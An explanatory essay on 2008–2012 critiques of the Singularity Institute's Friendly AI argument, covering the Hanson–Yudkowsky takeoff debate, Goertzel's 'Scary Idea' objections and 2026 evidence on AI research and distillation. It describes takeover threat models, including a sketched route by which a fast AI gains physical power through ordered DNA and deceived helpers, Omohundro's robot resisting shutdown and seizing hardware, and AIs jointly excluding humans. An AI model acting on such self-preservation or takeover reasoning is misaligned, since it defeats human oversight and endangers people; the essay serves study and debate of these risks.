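# Early critiques of the Singularity Institute's case for Friendly AI, 2008–2012

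## The Singularity Institute's argument for Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Through the 2000s it argued that AGI would probably destroy humanity unless its builders first worked out its goals with great care. It used the term "Friendly AI" for a very powerful AI with the right goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, wrote most of the theory and did most of the arguing. The institute's founding is usually dated to 2000, though Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives 2001. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011 and also spoke for the institute. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

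Much of the debate over the institute's ideas took place on two blogs. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted his critique there in 2012. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, published his critique on his own blog in 2010. He had begun as an admirer, and his endorsement at the start of Yudkowsky's near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

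### The argument in six steps

The institute's case is scattered over a decade of texts. Besides the 2001 book, the main ones are an essay, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004); Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) edited; and a short official summary, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010). Put together, they give this argument:

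1. AGI is possible, and nobody can rule out that it will arrive within decades.
2. An AGI may improve itself quickly and become far more capable than people.
3. It will pursue goals, so its actions will push the world toward some outcomes and away from others.
4. Most of the goals it could have leave no room for humans.
5. Human values are complex, so a goal that captures them only roughly can still be disastrous.
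6. The theory of safe goals therefore has to exist before the AI does.

The institute's texts differ on how likely disaster was. Yudkowsky, writing alone in 2004, was the bluntest, saying of dabblers who build a powerful AI without solving the problem of its goals, "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya." In the 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that many AI designs "could" cause extinction, but said they were not predicting whether things would go well or badly. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm argued only that the result could be disastrous if a self-improving AI became too powerful to stop and its goals differed from human ones.

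The claim that AGI is possible got the least attention. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, and that the field's founders in the 1950s had badly underestimated the difficulty. They argued only that past failed predictions don't prove it will never be built.

### Recursive self-improvement

An AI that improves its own design also gets better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good described this process, recursive self-improvement, in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky contrasted it with human learning and evolution. People learn, but their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago. Natural selection improves organisms, but the process of mutation and selection itself hardly changes. An AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the system that makes the improvements.

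Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic uses the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction to show how slow progress could suddenly turn fast. In Chicago in 1942, physicists stacked uranium and graphite in layers. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on whether k, roughly the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, was above or below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. One generation of neutrons took about a tenth of a second, so two minutes held 1,200 generations, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2.

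Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement has its own k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is 0.9994, a chain averages about 1,700 improvements before it stops, but if k is 1.0006, the expected chain has no end. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, and the nuclear reaction still took off abruptly.

The analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible but not that one is likely, because nobody had measured k for AI research, and k might change as the work goes on. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that diminishing returns could slow progress, since the easiest improvements come first. They still expected a fast rate, partly because there might be a glut of hardware by the time someone wrote the right software. Yudkowsky himself made stronger claims. In 2001 he treated an extremely fast takeoff as the most likely scenario, and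 in 2008 he gave sharp jumps "the dominant probability", while saying that he could not do a precise calculation.

He also had a reason to plan for the fast case however likely it was. An AI that stays safe through a sudden increase in intelligence should also stay safe through a gradual one, but an AI designed only for a gradual increase might not stay safe through a sudden one.

Speed matters to the argument because a head start might give an AI power over the physical world. Yudkowsky sketched one way a very fast mind inside a computer could gain it. The AI would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, pay someone to mix the vials or trick them into it, and use the resulting molecular machinery to build better machinery. He guessed that this might take a week, and he openly said that he had made the scenario up. If something like it is right,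 the goals of the first AI to cross the threshold decide the outcome for everybody.

### Goals and indifference

Knowing how powerful an AI is isn't enough to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky called the mistake of assuming otherwise the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He said pessimists make the same mistake when they argue that we should not build an AI because it could wipe us out.

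The institute usually filled this gap with the utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent acts to maximize the score. The best-known argument about what follows from having one is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper the AI researcher Steve Omohundro wrote for the first AGI conference in 2008. He argued that systems with quite different goals will share certain "drives". His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it scores better if it prevents people from switching it off. More hardware would make it play better, so it has reason to acquire hardware, whoever owns it. If its programmers gave it a different goal, it would play less chess, so it has reason to protect its goal too. The robot would have these drives even though nobody programmed them in. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract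 the drives, but they would have to do so deliberately.

"Friendly" and "Unfriendly", with capitals, describe an AI's goals and resulting behaviour, not warmth or anger. In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and said he did not mean a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) likewise describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. An Unfriendly AI need not bear anyone ill will. For example, a very powerful AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, then an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might convert the whole solar system into computers because more computing power makes a solution more likely, killing the people in it.

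Yudkowsky discussed this example in 2001 as something a sceptic might raise, and it did not worry him much. Everyone in the audience can see at once that the behaviour is unfriendly, so he thought it might be possible to build an AI that sees it too. By 2008 he was stressing that an AI does not receive its code as instructions it can review and question. "The code is the AI," he wrote, in response to people who asked whether the AI would surely know that its makers meant something else. The AI may understand perfectly well what the programmers meant, but it will act on that understanding only if something in its code makes it do so.

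Most goals leave no room for humans because people need energy and matter to live, and a powerful AI whose goal has nothing to do with people would have other uses for both. Yudkowsky wrote that people are "made out of atoms" that the AI "can use for something else".

Even if most possible goals would be fatal, that is little evidence about the goals that actual programmers would end up with, because programmers do not choose goals at random. Yudkowsky himself warned against generalising over all possible minds. The institute needed a further reason to think that programmers who were aiming for a good goal would fail.

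### Why nearly right was not good enough

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of the complexity of human values came from a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a tiny picture of a smiley face might satisfy the recogniser as well as a real smile and would take far fewer resources to make, so a superintelligence with those values could end up filling the galaxy with such pictures.

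Such a system would appear to work for as long as anyone could fix it. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong, it can get them in other ways and may resist correction. Yudkowsky compared this to a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted all 100 photographs that its makers had held back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it, because the makers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Yudkowsky said in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal.

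In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. That is a fair point about terminology, but the worry remains because any reward signal has to serve as a proxy for human happiness, and its designers can check the proxy only in situations they can produce.

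In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky represented human values as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he noted that people don't really run on utility functions. He argued that a programmer who writes ten commandments for an AI might roughly capture the first ten terms but would leave out the rest, from U₁₁ to, say, U₂₄₅. An AI that maximises only those ten will sacrifice any amount of the others for a slight gain. It might, for example, keep people safe from harm by taking away their liberty.

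### Theory first, and with proofs

The conclusion about timing follows fairly directly from this. Faster computers let people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but they don't make its goals safer. If a powerful AI might also resist correction, its makers have to get the goals right on the first try, and Yudkowsky thought the groundwork would take years. He added that if no sharp jumps materialised, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making a majority of AIs Friendly.

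Critics often objected that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI that can rewrite its own code can rewrite its goals. The institute replied that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't currently want people to die. An AI that judges each change by its present goals has the same kind of reason to keep those goals.

But the AI could still make a mistake when changing its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a million code changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. If the risk per change were one in a million, the AI would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. Testing can't provide the reliability this requires. Yudkowsky's model was the design of a computer chip with 155 million transistors. Engineers guide a theorem-proving program to a formal proof that the design is valid,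 and a simple checker then verifies every step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The hope was to prove something about what the AI was trying to do, though not that it would succeed. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, couldn't establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that the computer was searching for winning positions.

This ruled out many existing AI techniques. Yudkowsky considered evolutionary programming too random for the purpose and neural networks, which later became the basis of the field's leading systems, too opaque. He dreaded a world with many powerful techniques, none of which anyone could use to build a Friendly AI.

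In 2004 he had rated keeping a goal fixed through self-modification as the easiest of three problems, calling it "relatively straightforward" in theory. He considered it harder to choose something nice to do with the AI, and hardest to design a framework for the goal that would not wipe out humanity by default.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, as an answer to the problem of choosing something nice for the AI to do. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition". CEV extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were",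 and had grown up farther together, and it should act where those wishes agree.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolated wishes to be able to stop something more easily than start it. If those wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI was to call a programmer or shut itself down.

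CEV was meant as a starting point that would first work out what humanity would like to run in its place, so that the programmers would not have to settle moral philosophy for all time. Yudkowsky thought this was better than any fixed list of principles, because there would be no way to correct the list if it was wrong. According to the 2010 summary, an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

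The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea. It would be very difficult to build, and human values may not converge. The planned shutdown only partly solves the second problem, because the AI would first need a reliable way to tell real agreement from an artefact of its own method, and the programmers would have to supply it. Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. He declared parts of his essay obsolete two days after writing it, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

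Of the three critics, Hanson most disputed step 2, the claim that an AI could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. Karnofsky disputed step 3, the assumption that a powerful AI must pursue goals. Goertzel disputed step 4, which infers a probable catastrophe from the vast range of possible goals.

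## Robin Hanson in 2008: would one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson accepted much of the institute's argument. In posts he exchanged with Yudkowsky in 2008, he agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost without precedent, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. He also expected economic growth to accelerate enormously, and thought machine workers might cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly sixteen years to about a month.

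Hanson doubted that one AI project would outgrow the rest of the world. A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in days or weeks. A local takeoff is one in which a single AI or project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson, unlike most critics, objected to the locality rather than the speed. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

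Much of the urgency of Friendly AI depends on whether one AI project would outgrow the rest of the world. If one AI ends up in charge of everything, its goals decide the future, whereas a bad AI that develops alongside thousands of others, with different owners and customers, has to deal with all of them. Hanson was glad that Yudkowsky was working on the first case, but he feared that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect more likely ones. The scenario he favoured was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software.

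### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The firm plans to spend millions improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team did so for years, and in a single session in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because good tools also need thousands of small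 improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. The new tools made Engelbart's engineers somewhat faster, but not enough to speed up the next round of tools much. Yudkowsky compared this to buying a bond with a low interest rate. The distinction is fair because human brains did most of the engineering, and no tool improved the brains. But Yudkowsky still has to show that an AI's loop would be much stronger.

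Hanson also listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead widens when early wins make later wins easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards or own parts of one another, and when they need each other's products. He noted that the first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, while the first farmers and the first industrialists did not, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more in the later cases. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added one he thought decisive, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

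### Architecture and content

Hanson used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" to mean its many small, separable parts. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, developers can buy, share and copy the pieces, so the whole sector may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. If most of the improvement comes from a few architectural insights, a team that finds them first could get far ahead of everyone else.

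Hanson thought minds were like cities. New York works well because of many details that nobody fully understands, so people don't worry that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that takes over the world. He also admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a computer knew enough to learn for itself. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, and that intelligence was about being able to learn.

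Later developments in AI partly support both of them. Systems that learn from data overtook systems built on hand-coded knowledge, and Hanson seems to have been wrong to call it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. But the data includes a huge amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense, and much of the progress has come from using more data and computing power with similar designs.

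Hanson illustrated the architectural view with a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its effectiveness and so helps it find the next one. This would multiply the project's power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" for a takeover. He guessed that a takeover would need growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, because the AI would start out far less capable than one human and have to become stronger than a world of billions.

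Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, by which time it would have invented molecular nanotechnology and could use that to grow further. The twenty insights that Hanson dismissed would give a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, which is enough to take Yudkowsky's AI through this decisive stage. So much of the disagreement was about where to start counting and how much nanotechnology would do afterwards.

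That still leaves the question of whether the insights exist and how fast anyone could find them. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution put the human brain together haphazardly, that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that scientists waste most of their thinking time. He said that correcting the waste alone might speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Likewise, someone can see flaws in the brain without knowing how to build a mind, which I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires somebody or something to be able to do.

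### Changing the optimiser

Yudkowsky expected a break with the past mainly because a self-improving AI would change the optimiser itself, which evolution and human brains had hardly ever done. In his terms, the AI would have no "protected" level, so he thought past economic growth was the wrong guide to it.

Hanson tested this idea against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should follow changes in how people think, such as writing and science. But farming more plausibly led to writing than the other way round, and scientific thinking had appeared many times before industry without achieving much. The jumps that came with the first humans, farming and industry also seem to have been of similar size, though only the first involved a new kind of brain. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who admitted that he hadn't thought of farming when considering major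 innovations. The test has only three data points, though, and none involves a system that can redesign its own mind.

To show how a strong feedback loop changes growth, Yudkowsky imagined a civilisation of uploaded human minds, which run as software on chips they design. Suppose computers double in speed with every eighteen months of research. After the first doubling, the uploads think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of research take nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. On this schedule, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 calendar months.

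In the continuous version, t is calendar time and y is the research time that the uploads have experienced. Computer speed is eʸ. Since speed is also the rate at which experienced time passes,

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

If y is 0 at the start, C is 1. At t = 0.9, y is 2.3 and the uploads think ten times as fast as at the start. At t = 0.99, y is 4.6 and they think a hundred times as fast. At t = 1, y and their thinking speed are both infinite. One unit of t is about 26 months, less than the 36 months of the stepwise version, because the uploads speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling.

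Yudkowsky said that none of this would happen. Physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time, and if chip progress stalled until ten years of research had been done, the uploads would still experience all ten years, however little time passed outside. He wanted only to show how running on your own chips differs from merely using them. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the next doubling from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen.

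Hanson found the model too stark. In a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, he wrote, and the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. If you pick two of them and leave out everything else, "including diminishing returns", you can get growth to infinity on paper. It's easy to see how much this matters by replacing eʸ with a rule under which each further year of research adds less speed than the last, such as √(1 + y):

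| Calendar time t | y if speed is eʸ | y if speed is √(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.24 |
| 1 | unbounded | 1.25 |

Both columns have the loop, so its presence can't settle the argument. The explosion comes from the assumption that research keeps yielding exponential gains. Yudkowsky knew this, and told Hanson that most AIs would not take off in this way. A more important limit for this dispute is that the model describes a whole civilisation speeding up together, so even if it were right in every detail, it couldn't show whether one project would get ahead of the others.

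### If no single AI takes over

In his closing post, "Wrapping Up", Hanson said that locality was the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had skipped a harder question. He thought it much easier to argue that AIs won't outpace each other than that they won't, as a group, outpace humans. He argued that AIs with no built-in concern for people would find it easy and hugely profitable to exclude the slow and defenceless humans from the system.

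Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions, such as property rights, to keep the peace among themselves. He said the same institutions protect people, and that it is "far from easy" to exterminate one group of owners without making every other owner nervous. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving institutions too much credit. He said human economies work partly because evolution gave people a sense of honour, and that in places where officials lack it, they rob bus passengers. Hanson thought honour mattered in small groups but large-scale cooperation depended on rules and enforcement, and he said most economists agreed with him.

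Hanson's argument holds only if the AIs cannot draw a stable line between themselves and humans. People have often drawn such lines. In the nineteenth century, American settlers held titles, enforceable in court, to land that their government had taken from Native Americans, and the taking did not weaken property rights among the settlers. Hanson conceded elsewhere in the debate that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients". He expected them to enforce more limited claims, such as to land or sunlight, and thought that even a tiny share of so rich an economy would be plenty to live on. That may be right, but then people's safety depends on their needing few resources, and on the AIs finding it riskier to violate people's claims than to honour them.

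Yudkowsky's answer, that this was a "trivial coordination problem", also has a gap, because it assumes that the AIs would see themselves as one side. AIs that work for rival firms and states might have more in common with their owners than with each other, and Hanson asked why anyone should assume that an AI not specially designed to be friendly would be purely selfish. Still, Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point. If AIs could collectively push people aside, their goals matter even without a local takeoff.

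The remedy is different in a gradual, crowded world, where there is time to find mistakes and somebody to hold responsible for them. Hanson compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any harm their dogs do. Insurers would then want tests, and would slow development where the results looked bad. He also suggested that rival projects swap shares so that the losers would mind losing less. Yudkowsky didn't trust tests to get an AI's values right, for the reason his tank story illustrates.

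### From Jane Street to AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 after it, when twenty fewer people voted. Hanson claimed a win but said it probably meant little, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

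Much of the argument was about why humans outpaced chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took the gap between the two as a sign that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture, which gives little benefit until a species has enough of it and a great deal after that. But such a threshold can itself put one group decisively ahead. As Hanson said, chimpanzees could not copy what humans had. His case for a shared takeoff therefore depends on AI projects being better at copying each other than chimpanzees are at copying humans, which seems a safe assumption as long as the projects can see what the leader is doing.

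In the LessWrong discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one reader argued that governments start with more resources than firms and keep secrets better. The United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and four years would be a very long lead for a project with human-level AI. The reader also reported Hanson's view that the Manhattan Project was a wartime anomaly and that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long.

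Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to recast the dispute as a question about the returns an AI gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking. In the "fizzle" case, returns are logarithmic. A thousand units of work produce about 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the figure only to 6.915. In the "combustion" case, which he attributed to Hanson without having confirmed it with him, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small share. In the "explosion" case, one AI gets large returns quickly enough to outpace the rest.

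How quickly an AI improves itself depends on how long each round of improvement takes. The reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile doubled every two minutes only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. With the same multiplication factor but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software or rent more servers benefits at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them. Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, mainly because the evolutionary steps towards human intelligence had not required exponentially more effort each time. But he called the size of the returns an open problem and asked for models precise enough that historical evidence could refute them. Hanson had been asking him for something similar since 2008.

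Hanson didn't change his view much either. He later wrote in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, since one fairly simple design had made centuries of human knowledge of the game unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task, and that a general mind might need a great many tools as good as this one. AlphaGo Zero counts against the idea that machines must always inherit human content. It is weaker evidence about subjects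 where a program can't play millions of practice games against itself and know for certain who won.

### AI research and copying in 2026

AI now does some of the work that Yudkowsky's feedback loop requires. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. On each of eight AI research tasks, the models and human experts described experiments, and a separate AI programmer, the same for all of them, ran these on a single graphics processor. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert.

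This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, a substitution they called naive, the estimated chance of runaway progress driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Hanson's diminishing returns would produce this pattern, because models would reach the human mark sooner and sooner but would not move beyond it at the same accelerating pace.

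The tasks also have clear scores and quick feedback, which much research lacks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would become useful for improving AI, and this feedback loop is getting stronger. That supports a fast takeoff more than a local one, because the leader's best research assistant is partly a product that other people can use. Jaffe and Sherburn had access to Opus 5.5 even though they work at P-Zero Research, not Anthropic, and their list of current frontier models also includes one from OpenAI.

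Rivals can also learn from a leading model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the spread of distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different architectures would struggle to share what they had learned, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Distillation avoids this problem because the student model needs only the teacher's answers.

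Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Either account fits Hanson's case, since he expected followers to gain both from leaks and from many small improvements of their own. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned, according to AsiaOne, that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It also works only on models whose answers outsiders can get. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own research, rivals could not distill it, and the laboratory's lead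 could grow without their knowing how large it was.

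## Ben Goertzel in 2010: is catastrophe likely without a proof of safety?

Unlike Hanson, Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself. He led OpenCog, an open-source project that got its seed money in 2008 from the institute and his company, Novamente. He was the institute's Director of Research while it was helping to fund OpenCog, though he said OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He gave up the title after the institute dropped the project but stayed on as an advisor. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as an advisor the year after his critique.

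Goertzel (2010) wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in response to hostile comments on his blog. He had posted about his AGI work, and many readers who shared the institute's views commented that they hoped he would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". The post appeared on 29 October, and IEET, a technology think tank, also carried it on its website.

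Goertzel gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the claim that moving toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could too, but he objected to the words "highly likely".

### Four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found a clear argument for the Scary Idea. So he put one together himself, from four premises, and gave his opinion of each:

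1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, but he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with other beings.
2. Human value is fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them. He doubted this, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
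3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and people would have little hope of stopping it. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design is likely to end badly for humans. He had no strong sense of the odds, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to discover.

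Goertzel said the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises, but even that may be too generous. In his reconstruction of the argument, a hard takeoff will "probably" happen and will then "probably" produce an unfriendly mind. If each "probably" means 70 per cent, the chance of both is 49 per cent.

Readers on LessWrong thought Goertzel had misunderstood the claim that human value is fragile. They thought it was very hard to give a machine roughly human values in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimated the difficulty. This worried them more than the possibility that an AGI with such values would drift away from them. Theirs is the better reading of the institute's argument, since Hibbard's smile-recognising machine would go wrong without any drift. Goertzel partly agreed with them elsewhere in the post, where he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting"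 and said that people mostly grasp it through experience rather than explicit statements.

Goertzel's best objection to the random-mind premise came in 2012, when he pointed out that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, an informal draft from that March, tried to answer him. It argued that an AGI would have a hard time arriving at the concepts people use, so its builders could try to give it a good goal and fail.

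### Possible or likely?

Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute's supporters kept treating a possible disaster as a likely one. He described a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of the institute told his students, in his paraphrase, that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was building a random mind, and she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he'd had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and several others.

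Even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would justify a lot of effort on precautions, but "better safe than sorry" is a weaker reason to stop building AGI. Goertzel thought AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, and he parodied the Holocaust comment by saying that those who hold back beneficial AGI over speculative fears are "killing my grandma". He also thought that humanity would not stop voluntarily. These objections wouldn't matter much if disaster were 90 per cent likely, but at 5 per cent the harm done by delay matters, and so does whether a delay would make anyone safer.

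One LessWrong reader did offer a reason to think disaster likely. The reader argued that software nearly always has bugs in its untested parts, so a self-improving AGI will probably have bugs in whatever is supposed to stop it from killing people. But programmers usually get to fix their bugs. The comparison implies catastrophe only if the first serious bug leaves nobody able to fix it, so the argument still depends on something like a hard takeoff.

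Another reader asked whether Goertzel's own fears were so different from the Scary Idea. Goertzel had admitted that "nasty people" might take early AGIs and hastily build a superhuman one that did terrible things of its own accord. He called this a real risk but a distinct one. The difference is small, since in both cases somebody builds a superhuman AGI without making it safe and it harms people.

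### What a proof could do

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about the real world has to assume something about physics, and physicists revise their theories. No proof could rule out, in his admittedly outlandish example, aliens waiting to eat everyone once humanity reaches an IQ of 333. A proof also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into one. He dismissed Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition as great science fiction. He thought an AGI would learn human values best by living among people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee.

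Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a practical AGI would stick to its goal, even if that goal were precise. His own design, GOLEM, was an AI that might keep its original goals even while radically rewriting itself. He considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He suspected that any mind efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable.

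The objection from physics is weak, because engineers depend on current physics for everything they build. Unpredictability is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example partly answers it by showing that we can know a program's aim without being able to predict its moves. Goertzel needed to show that an efficient mind's goals would be unpredictable too, and his only evidence for this was hints from neuroscience and his own design work.

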